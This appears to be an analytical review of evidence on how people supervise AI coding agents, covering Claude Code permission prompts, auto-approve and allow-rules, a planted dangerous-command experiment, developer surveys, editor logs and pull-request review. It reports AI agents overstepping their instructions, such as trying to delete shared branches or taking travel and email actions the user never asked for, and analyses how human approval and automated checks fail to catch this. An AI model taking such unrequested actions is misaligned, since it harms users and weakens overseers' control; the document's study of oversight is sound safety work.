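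The Copilot evidence adds to this concern, because heavy users there already differed from light users in their first days and individuals changed little afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in its March 2026 report on Claude's chat app. People who had used that app for at least six months refined work with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a task outright. This is roughly the opposite of the auto-approve pattern in Claude Code, so growing experience does not seem to lead to more delegation in every product.

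Anthropic could check for survivorship bias by examining the early sessions of only the users who later reached 750 sessions. If they used auto-approve in 40% of sessions at the start, experience would explain none of the rise. If they started at 20%, they must have changed their behavior, although better models could still be the reason.

The default setting also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Everyone began with manual approval unless they changed it, so some of the increase may come from people who would have preferred auto-approve from the first day but only discovered it later. Others may have found a safer way to avoid the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can damage. A programmer who sets one up has less need to approve each command, and has arguably become more careful.

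On the other hand, counting only full auto-approve leaves out users who have exempted only some actions from approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without an approval request. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. If people add such rules as they gain experience, the real decline in approvals is larger than the curve shows.

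Auto mode is now the default, so most beginners see few approval requests, and their behavior can be used to test Anthropic's explanation. If interruptions replace approvals, these beginners should interrupt about as often as experienced users did before the switch. If people learn from experience when to step in, beginners should still interrupt rarely at first and more often as they gain experience. The comparison would be imperfect, because the models have changed and auto mode blocks some of the actions that a person might have interrupted.

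### Are experienced users watching?

Even a real rise in interruptions would not show that people watch closely. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and during those turns they could have been reading every line or not watching at all.

Small studies suggest that many people don't watch the agent continuously while it works. Of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed, one said they would give the agent an instruction, do something else and come back to inspect the result, and another said they scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants had a panel that displayed the agent's steps, but they did not follow it continuously. Some consulted it often to keep a sense of control, while others cared mainly about the outcome. Neither study sorted people by experience, so experienced users might still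 watch more than beginners do.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected a larger set of logs from outside Anthropic, with almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, although this step made up only 0.1% of all actions. A user who objects at that point can read the finished plan and need not have watched the agent beforehand.

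Interruptions are also a small part of how these developers push back on the agent. They interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after 45.7% of turns they sent a message that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model labeled these messages, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time in a test on 100 examples. So the exact share is uncertain, but a tenfold difference is too large for labeling errors to explain. A user who interrupted less and corrected the finished work more would look less vigilant in Anthropic's figures.

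Both rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, which may still be consistent with the rise in Anthropic's data. Baumann and colleagues plotted the rates by calendar date, and the number of code projects in the collection more than tripled between April and September, so new users could have hidden a rise among those who stayed. The sample is also unusual, since about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, and sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely are missing.

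Anthropic's figures by tenure don't count the errors that users missed. If users interrupt more often, they could be catching a larger share of the agent's mistakes, or the agent could be making more mistakes. In a later test, Anthropic planted a dangerous command and measured how often users caught it, but only within a single session.

*SWE-chat* provides indirect evidence on missed errors. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each commit, which is when a developer saves changes to the project. The scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, 0.15 where the developer and agent had both contributed, and 0.12 where the developer had written everything. Yet developers pushed back at about the same rate in all three kinds of session. The projects may have differed in other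 ways, and a third of the vulnerabilities were of a single type. Still, developers can evidently object at a steady rate while the rate of errors they miss changes.

This matters more as people hand over more of the work. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% by late summer.

### Knowing the tool and knowing the task

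The expertise report covers about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but it averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it can't be used to track how anyone's habits changed over time. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

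Permission requests therefore concern the part of the work that people have mostly handed over. This may help explain why users reject plans far more often than individual commands. Someone who has stopped approving commands could still be supervising the decisions they consider their own.

Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, which has little to do with how long they have used Claude Code. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, even in their 750th Claude Code session. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

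Of the sessions rated novice, 15% ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33% of those rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. If people who give up on sessions also tend to give up on the product, those who reach 750 sessions will know more about their tasks than beginners do, and may have known more from the start.

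The report can't show that experts check more, because Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it more than it corrected them. Users who checked were therefore more likely to receive a high rating. Better evidence comes from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where programming skill, unlike experience with AI agents, was associated with catching more defects.

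Long use might weaken the knowledge people need to check AI answers. Some engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 feared they were losing coding skills by delegating so much. One worried less about being able to do the work alone than about being able to supervise Claude safely. Others occasionally practiced without Claude to keep up their skills.

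## Permission prompts with a planted dangerous command

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default. It reported in the announcement that users approved 97% of these prompts and rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. Anthropic also published an experiment in which 1,053 people each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The experiment measured how often people caught the command, which can't be determined from approval logs, but it tested each person only once.

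### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

A short calculation makes clear how little the approval rate depends on whether users catch dangerous commands. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $h$ the share of dangerous requests that a user refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

$$A = (1-q)(1-f) + q(1-h).$$

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous request and no others has an approval rate of 99.9%, while a user who refuses nothing has a rate of 100%. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests, or 30 in 1,000. If danger is that rare, at least 29 of every 30 refusals are of harmless commands, perhaps because the user wanted the job done another way. The approval rate would then mostly measure how often people refuse harmless requests.

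In March 2026, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. It did not explain how it calculated either figure, but if both measure the same thing, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. This could be because users became less careful, the agent proposed fewer unwanted commands, or the mix of users changed.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is hard to compare with the 3% rate for commands because many plan rejections are probably ordinary requests for revision. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, a user shown a plan in Claude Code can accept it or choose "No, keep planning" and describe what to change. A user may also send the same plan back several times. Someone who asks for a specific change has presumably read at least part of the plan, so the 39% figure is fair evidence that people pay attention to plans, but it does not show how often they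 would notice a dangerous step in one.

### Permissions that users grant in advance

Users can also stop many prompts by adding an allow-rule to a settings file. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had done this for shell commands. For 5% of users, the rule covered every shell command. Another 43% had let the agent run anything through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete or upload files.

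The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate excludes the commands that these settings let through.

Allow-rules could spread without any change in people's attitudes, such as growing carelessness, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it. If each user had a constant 2% chance per week of writing a first rule, the share with a rule after $n$ weeks would be $1 - 0.98^n$. That share would reach half after 34 weeks and still be growing by a percentage point a week, the rate Anthropic reported. This calculation ignores new users, who would slow the growth. The rise in auto-approve with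 tenure could have a similar cause.

People see fewer commands as they add rules that approve commands automatically. A programmer who loses patience with the prompts can write one rule that removes hundreds of later decisions.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

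Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the check had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped the other 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
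| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester and the automated check had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than the check alone. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses were unrelated to the check's. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize, which reduces the protection a second reviewer adds.

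With this many testers, sampling error alone puts the true catch rate between roughly 12% and 16%. But some refusals may have been unrelated to the danger. If testers refused 3% of prompts for other reasons, as Claude Code's users do, about 32 of them would have refused the planted command without recognizing it as dangerous. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the size of this correction is a guess.

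### From 17% to 5% within a session

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat, so the planted commands were probably no harder to recognize later in the sessions.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and 5% catch rates come from different people. Anthropic did not give the size of either group. If catch rates at intermediate points lay between 17% and 5%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that roughly 28% of testers at most were in the late group. That is fewer than 300 people and about 15 refusals. If the group was much smaller, a few more refusals would have changed the 5% noticeably.

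Anthropic did not explain how the vendor chose when the planted command would appear. If it appeared after roughly the same number of minutes for everyone, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be those who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the danger at the start of the session too. Longer sessions may also have involved different tasks or more tired testers. Randomly choosing the number of prompts before the dangerous one would remove the first problem.

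The fall might also reflect a growing reluctance to refuse anything, rather than a reduced ability to recognize danger. In the signal-detection account described earlier, someone who refuses 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones has a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.93. Someone who refuses 5% and 0.5% has the same sensitivity, but needs much stronger evidence of danger before refusing. The user lets more dangerous commands through under either explanation, but comparing refusals of harmless prompts early and late in the session would show which one is right.

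The decline took place within one session, so we can't infer from it what happens over months. A tester whose catch rate fell to 5% by the end of the day might return to 17% the next morning, and if this happened every day, there would be no long-term trend. Catch rates could also recover less each time, which the experiment could not have detected.

Users could catch fewer dangerous commands over the months even if their attention recovered completely overnight, if their sessions became longer. For example, a user might see 20 prompts per session as a beginner and 100 later on. If this user catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts every day and 5% after that, the average catch rate would fall from 17% to 11%. Planting dangerous commands repeatedly for the same people would separate this effect from a lasting change in how they review prompts.

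### Would people catch more in their own work?

Working on someone else's code probably made the testers less careful. They had no files of their own to lose, and they knew less about the project than a programmer who works on it every day. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have tried harder as a result. It is unclear how much they knew about programming, because the announcement calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart caption that Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, copied on *Simon Willison's Weblog* calls them "paid developers".

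People caught far more bad requests in two smaller experiments where such requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. One agent, for example, was allowed to send an auditor only summary totals but attached a file built from the raw invoices. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The table includes only the participants who saw a conventional prompt or had to approve every action.

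| Experiment | People | Bad requests per person | Bad requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 among many | 13.6% | Not published |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The rarity of the danger may explain part of the gap. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and recommends testing different proportions of bad requests. The participants' tasks also differed. In the two smaller studies they only reviewed requests, while Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and the prompts interrupted it. Programmers at work are closer to Anthropic's testers, both in how rarely they see dangerous requests and in having prompts interrupt their coding.

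The appearance of a bad request also strongly affects whether people catch it. In Yan's experiment, 27 of the 34 people stopped the assistant from posting publicly that they were traveling, but only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Many probably thought the call was helpful. A single catch rate for "dangerous actions" therefore depends heavily on which actions the researchers choose.

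Yan's participants did not stop more of the actions that went too far when they saw fewer prompts. For a second group of 44 people, an automated reviewer forwarded only 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven that went too far. This group stopped 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18 actions. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so reducing the hundreds of prompts a programmer sees could have a different effect.

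More information did seem to help in the other experiment. Participants who saw the user's original restrictions and a full log of the agent's actions stopped 67.5% of unsafe requests, while those who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45%. They also took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision, up from 16.3. At that pace, reviewing 50 prompts would take more than half an hour, which helps explain why people who want to finish their work read less.

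### How fair was the comparison with the automated check?

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its own product, and it chose both the dangerous commands and which results to report. The human catch rate could still be accurate, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design flaws to explain. But an automated check can catch clearly dangerous commands more easily than many real accidents.

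In real work, whether a command is dangerous often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic described an incident from its own log in which someone asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A programmer who reads the permission prompt knows what they intended, while an automated check has to infer it from the conversation.

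Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the risk but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people had caught at least those. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". The planted-command experiment suggests that few people review prompts that carefully, at least in a long session on a stranger's code.

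Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison covers people's own projects, which the experiment could not. But users had chosen their mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

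### What developers say about their approvals

Two studies from late 2026 asked developers how they handle permission requests, but neither followed anyone over time. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October, reports interviews with 18 practitioners followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default.

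A third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring." These self-reports are direct evidence, though retrospective, of a change we can only infer from usage logs. They don't show how large the change was or how long it took, and people may not notice their own attention slipping. Another interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

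In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If selective reading worked well, users could approve most prompts at a glance and still stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so either they were less selective than the survey respondents or selective reading works less well than people believe.

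The researchers also argue that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than a real preference. A permission system that learns from past approvals might therefore treat a tired user's clicks as a request to stop the prompts.

In November, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. The survey covered seven types of action, from installing software to reading passwords and other secrets. It found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%).

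Developers who approved actions without close review did not seem to make up for it by reading the finished code more carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave the agent more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards. A command can delete a database or upload a password without leaving a trace in the code, but only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what the agent had done.

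The survey results are evidence against the idea that experienced users replace approvals with other checks, but they don't rule it out. More than half of the respondents said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these people approve requests less carefully, and did not ask about allow-rules, which approve chosen commands in advance. A developer who has allowed all the routine commands sees prompts mostly for unusual ones, so "without close review" may mean something different for that person.

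Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who know about incidents may simply be more willing to admit their own shortcuts. Wu and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data fits that hypothesis, but it doesn't directly measure how closely people read the requests.

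### The new default ends the old data series

In August 2026, Anthropic extended the auto-mode default from individual and team plans to every plan, for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations with a special configuration for US health-privacy rules.

According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If permission prompts fell by the same factor, a session that once produced 90 would produce about 10. Few users would then reach the 50 prompts after which testers caught so little, but researchers would also have far fewer decisions from which to measure attention.

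The prompts that still appear are different too. Claude Code prompts the user after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. It also does so when a user-written rule requires it, or when the agent first tries to read a file outside the project. These requests are more unusual than the old ones, and some may be more dangerous. Users might therefore refuse a larger share even if they read no more carefully than before.

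The people who stay in manual mode will not be typical either. Suppose that before the change, one user in ten refused 12% of requests and the rest refused 2%. If everyone saw the same number of requests, the overall refusal rate was 3%. If only the first group stays in manual mode, the rate in the manual-mode log will rise to 12%, although nobody has become more careful.

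## What programmers do with AI-written code: two years of editor logs

Approval logs record what a programmer lets an agent do, but not what happens to the code it writes. Code editors recorded that before agents were common. Their earlier AI tools show a suggestion in grey text at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Companies judged these tools by their acceptance rates, and researchers later also counted edits, deletions and reviews. The researchers didn't plant errors, so their studies can't measure a catch rate, but two of the studies follow the same people for two years or more.

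### Accepting a suggestion in order to read it

Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant from Red Hat and IBM, writes code in Ansible, a language for automating system administration. Its suggestions are about six lines long. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 62,099 suggestions that 3,910 returning users received between April 2023 and May 2024. The users accepted 65.9% of them, but often changed or deleted the code afterwards.

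| What the user did | Suggestions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, kept unchanged | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted, edited less than half | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted, edited less than half but changed the module | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted, edited half or more | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Did not accept | 21,161 | 34.1% |

Sahoo and colleagues call the total of the first two rows, 49.1%, the strong acceptance rate. They count a changed module as a rejection because the module determines what the step does.

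Users deleted nearly one in five of the suggestions they had accepted. The logs don't show why, but Sahoo and colleagues point out that grey text is hard to review, so people may accept a suggestion to read it properly and then remove it. They would then be pressing Tab before checking the code, and if people picked up this habit as they got used to the tool, the acceptance rate would rise even though they checked as much as before. Other users may have been trying out different prompts and deleting the results.

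The strong acceptance rate is an improvement, but it doesn't measure checking either. It counts wrong code that nobody examined as accepted, and some good code as rejected. For example, of the 1,710 accepted suggestions in which users changed the module name, 346 only swapped the full name for a shorter form.

An acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions count as shown. Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* that programmers at Meta accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions from CodeCompose, the company's internal assistant. The researchers counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the programmer had a chance to read them.

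Leaving out suggestions that vanish quickly is sensible, because grey text can come and go as people type, but it makes the acceptance rate sensitive to typing habits. If 1,000 suggestions appear, 400 vanish too soon to count, and programmers accept 132 of the other 600, the acceptance rate is 22% with the cutoff and 13% without it. If programmers learn to type straight past suggestions they don't want, more of those suggestions will fall below the cutoff, and the acceptance rate will rise even though nobody is accepting more code. A cutoff applied to every suggestion would also drop those that programmers accept by reflex in half a second, which they are least likely to have checked.

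### Acceptance over a user's first months

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that the acceptance rate at one company rose from 4.7% to 38.0% over six months. The number of developers using the tool grew from 10 to 250 during the same rollout, so much of the rise could come from changes in who was using the tool rather than changes in how each developer used it.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect of familiarity. It compared about 66,000 accepted and rejected suggestions from six months of logs covering 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted more suggestions, and a larger share of them, in the previous seven days. The number of suggestions a developer had received in that time made no meaningful difference. The same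 factors stood out over windows of 30 and 60 days.

Jiang and colleagues see a possible feedback loop, in which satisfaction leads to trust and further use. But some developers may accept more suggestions than others from the start, which would produce the same pattern. The lack of an effect from past exposure is only weak evidence against the idea that people gradually start accepting whatever they see, because the number of suggestions someone gets over one week or over two months mostly reflects how much they code, not how long they have had the tool.

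The same logs also show that developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editor software. The company attributed this to code libraries changing while the model still relied on older training data. If so, the suggestions became less useful over time, although AI tools are usually assumed to improve. A researcher who saw only the falling acceptance rate might have concluded that developers were becoming more critical.

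### Five actions, month by month

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied programmers' general activity in the editor, not just their handling of suggestions. JetBrains, which makes code editors, gave them 151.9 million logged events from 800 devices, and they treated each device as one programmer. Every device was active in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and in October 2024. The 400 AI users had used JetBrains' AI Assistant at least once every month from April to October 2024, while the 400 non-users had never used it.

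For each device, the researchers counted five kinds of action per month over 24 months. They then fitted a regression to each count:

$$y_{im} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_i + \beta_2 m + \beta_3 G_i m + u_i + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $y_{im}$ is the count for device $i$ in month $m$, and $G_i$ is 1 for AI users and 0 for non-users. The term $u_i$ gives each device its own baseline, because some people type far more than others every month, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is the remaining variation. Non-users' counts change by $\beta_2$ per month, and AI users' counts change by $\beta_2 + \beta_3$.

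| Action | Monthly change, AI users | Monthly change, non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions (including backspace and undo) | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

The months here are calendar months, not months of experience with AI. The selection rule guarantees only that AI users were using the Assistant in the last six of the 24 months, and some may have started earlier. A straight line through the whole period therefore can't show whether people changed when they began using AI, or how they changed as they got used to it. The trends describe what happened over two years among people who ended up as regular users.

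### More correction, or only more code?

Dividing the trend in deletions by the trend in characters gives about 17 extra deletions per 100 extra characters for AI users, and about 10 for non-users. Because these are ratios of increases, they can't show alone whether AI users came to correct a larger share of what they wrote. An AI user who already made 17 deletions per 100 characters in October 2022 would still have been making about 17 at the end. Another who started at 20,000 characters and 2,000 deletions a month, or 10 per 100, would have reached about 13. The non-users' ratio is also imprecise, because it divides one small trend by another.

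Deletions are a crude measure. One keystroke can remove a single letter or fifty selected lines. The researchers didn't separate deletions of AI-written code from the rest, so the count includes typing errors and old code that the programmer no longer needed. If the count of typed characters excludes text the Assistant inserts, then accepting a long suggestion and trimming it would raise the ratio of deletions to typed characters, even if people didn't change how carefully they read.

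Some of the extra deletion is probably correction. Ansible Lightspeed's users deleted or heavily edited about a quarter of the suggestions they had accepted, and JetBrains users may well have done something similar. But a deletion shows at most that someone looked at a piece of code and didn't want it. It gives no information about the code they kept, which is where the undetected errors are.

Sergeyuk and colleagues treat debugging as a sign of defects, and suggest that AI users' steady number of debugging sessions may mean they caught errors earlier. But programmers also use a debugger to check code. AI users typed more over time but debugged no more often, so they debugged less per character. Non-users also debugged less per character, and their number of debugging sessions fell. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites an earlier study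 of more than 26,000 JetBrains users in which those with AI help ran their code, a rough proxy for manual testing, less often per hour. They may have tested less, or spent more of each hour writing prompts and reading suggestions.

The rise in window switching is just as hard to interpret, because the log records only that the programmer came back to the editor. While away, they may have been checking a suggestion against the documentation or asking ChatGPT for more code. Sergeyuk and colleagues think AI users may still turn to outside AI tools to validate or compare answers.

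The researchers also surveyed 62 other programmers who had used AI. Half said it had not changed how often they edited their own code, 43.5% said they edited more often and 6.5% less often. Sergeyuk and colleagues take the contrast with the logs as a sign that people don't notice how their work has changed. That's plausible, but the logs came from different people, and survey respondents asked about "your own code" may have left out what the AI wrote. One respondent was more suspicious of AI-written code ("I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy"), and most of that checking would not appear in a count of deletions.

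The selection of AI users adds survivorship bias, because anyone who tried the Assistant for two months and gave it up belonged to neither group. AI users were also more active in the editor overall, and a growing workload could have led them to both type more and adopt AI. Some non-users may have been using ChatGPT in a browser or another company's assistant throughout.

In 2024, AI in editors mostly completed lines and answered questions in a chat panel. A programmer who now asks an agent to write a whole feature may type and delete very little, so these logs would show almost no activity no matter how closely they read the result.

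### Ninety-five developers, asked twice

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional developers in October 2024 and again six months later. They asked whether using AI made people spend less or more time on six tasks, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). Among the 88 who answered these questions both times, the average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.16 for reviewing code and from 2.52 to 2.77 for testing, and fell from 2.10 to 1.92 for writing code. None of these changes was statistically significant.

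The balance between kinds of work did shift significantly. Vella and Blincoe calculated one average for verification (reviewing, testing and debugging) and another for creation (designing, writing and restructuring code). The gap between the two averages grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points in favor of verification.

About 40% of this shift came from a drop in the creation score, so it is not quite the same as people checking more. The testing score stayed below 3, which means that on average people still felt they spent less time testing with AI than without it. People who did spend more time on review may still have given each change less attention if they had more code to review.

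The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Ratings for time spent reviewing rose for 40% of people and fell for 23%. One developer recalled that six months earlier they had worked "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another reported spending more time considering whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

Vella and Blincoe did not record how long people had used AI before the first survey, so some may have been beginners and others may have had two years of experience. Between the surveys, 82% of participants changed their combination of tools. The study can therefore show that the same people's reports changed, but not whether familiarity with AI caused the change. The sample also excludes anyone who had stopped using AI.

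### Twice the changes, half the share with comments

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

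Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was about the same among developers who were at the company at both times, so new hires don't explain it. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. People reviewed a shrinking share of them.

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
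| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than in early 2025, but the share that received comments fell by nearly half. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it later had 310, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The number that got a review with a comment rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

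The checking rate can therefore fall without anyone becoming more trusting or less careful, because AI produces more than people have time to read. The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may reflect habituation, but a reviewer with twice as many requests would have been under pressure to skim anyway. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline was due to a management decision.

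As with permission prompts, a silent approval doesn't show whether anyone read the change. The share of pull requests that were eventually merged doesn't show this either, although its gradual fall from 91% to 85% might, on its own, suggest that reviewers had become stricter.

### Did reviewers treat AI-written changes differently?

He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. After the company set its goal, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. They were just as likely to get a human review and went through the same number of rounds of revision. Reviewers apparently checked AI-written code no less carefully than other code, though review of both became less thorough.

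He and colleagues interpret the extra comments and time as greater engagement by reviewers. The comments support that interpretation, but the time is weaker evidence because it includes hours when a request waited while an overloaded reviewer did something else. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-authored, and the labeled ones may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. The pattern may differ elsewhere. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code.

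The closest evidence to a curve by tenure is an analysis that aligned each developer's reviews by the month they started using AI. Developers reviewed more after adopting AI, and their approvals without comment grew faster than their reviews with comments. But most of them started in the wave of adoption that followed the company's announcement, so they gained experience largely while the review load was rising. The analysis allowed for a one-time shift at the announcement but not for a continuing rise in load. It also measured experience from when people began writing code with AI, which may not be when they began reviewing AI-written code.

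In the study, growth in developers' output was more closely related to the number of AI-written lines they had accumulated than to the number of months since they had started. This is partly because people who produce more code also accumulate lines faster. Still, two people who adopted a tool six months ago can have very different amounts of practice with it, so a study of checking should measure tenure in both months and accumulated AI-written lines.

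### What reverted changes can miss

Reverting a change means undoing it after it has taken effect, usually because it broke something. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly while output doubled. If careless review had let through many more bad changes, that share would probably have risen. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

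Before developers can revert a defective change, somebody has to notice the defect. Let $d$ be the share of changes with a serious defect, $s$ the share of those defects that somebody notices, and $v$ the share of noticed defects that developers deal with by reverting the change rather than patching it. Then

$$\text{revert share} = d\,s\,v, \qquad \text{unnoticed defects per change} = d\,(1-s).$$

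Suppose 4% of changes are defective, and programmers notice half of the defects and revert half of those they notice. They then revert 1% of all changes. If the defective share rises to 6% and programmers notice only a third of the defects, but still revert half of those they notice, they again revert 1% of all changes. Unnoticed defects, however, have doubled from 2 to 4 per 100 changes.

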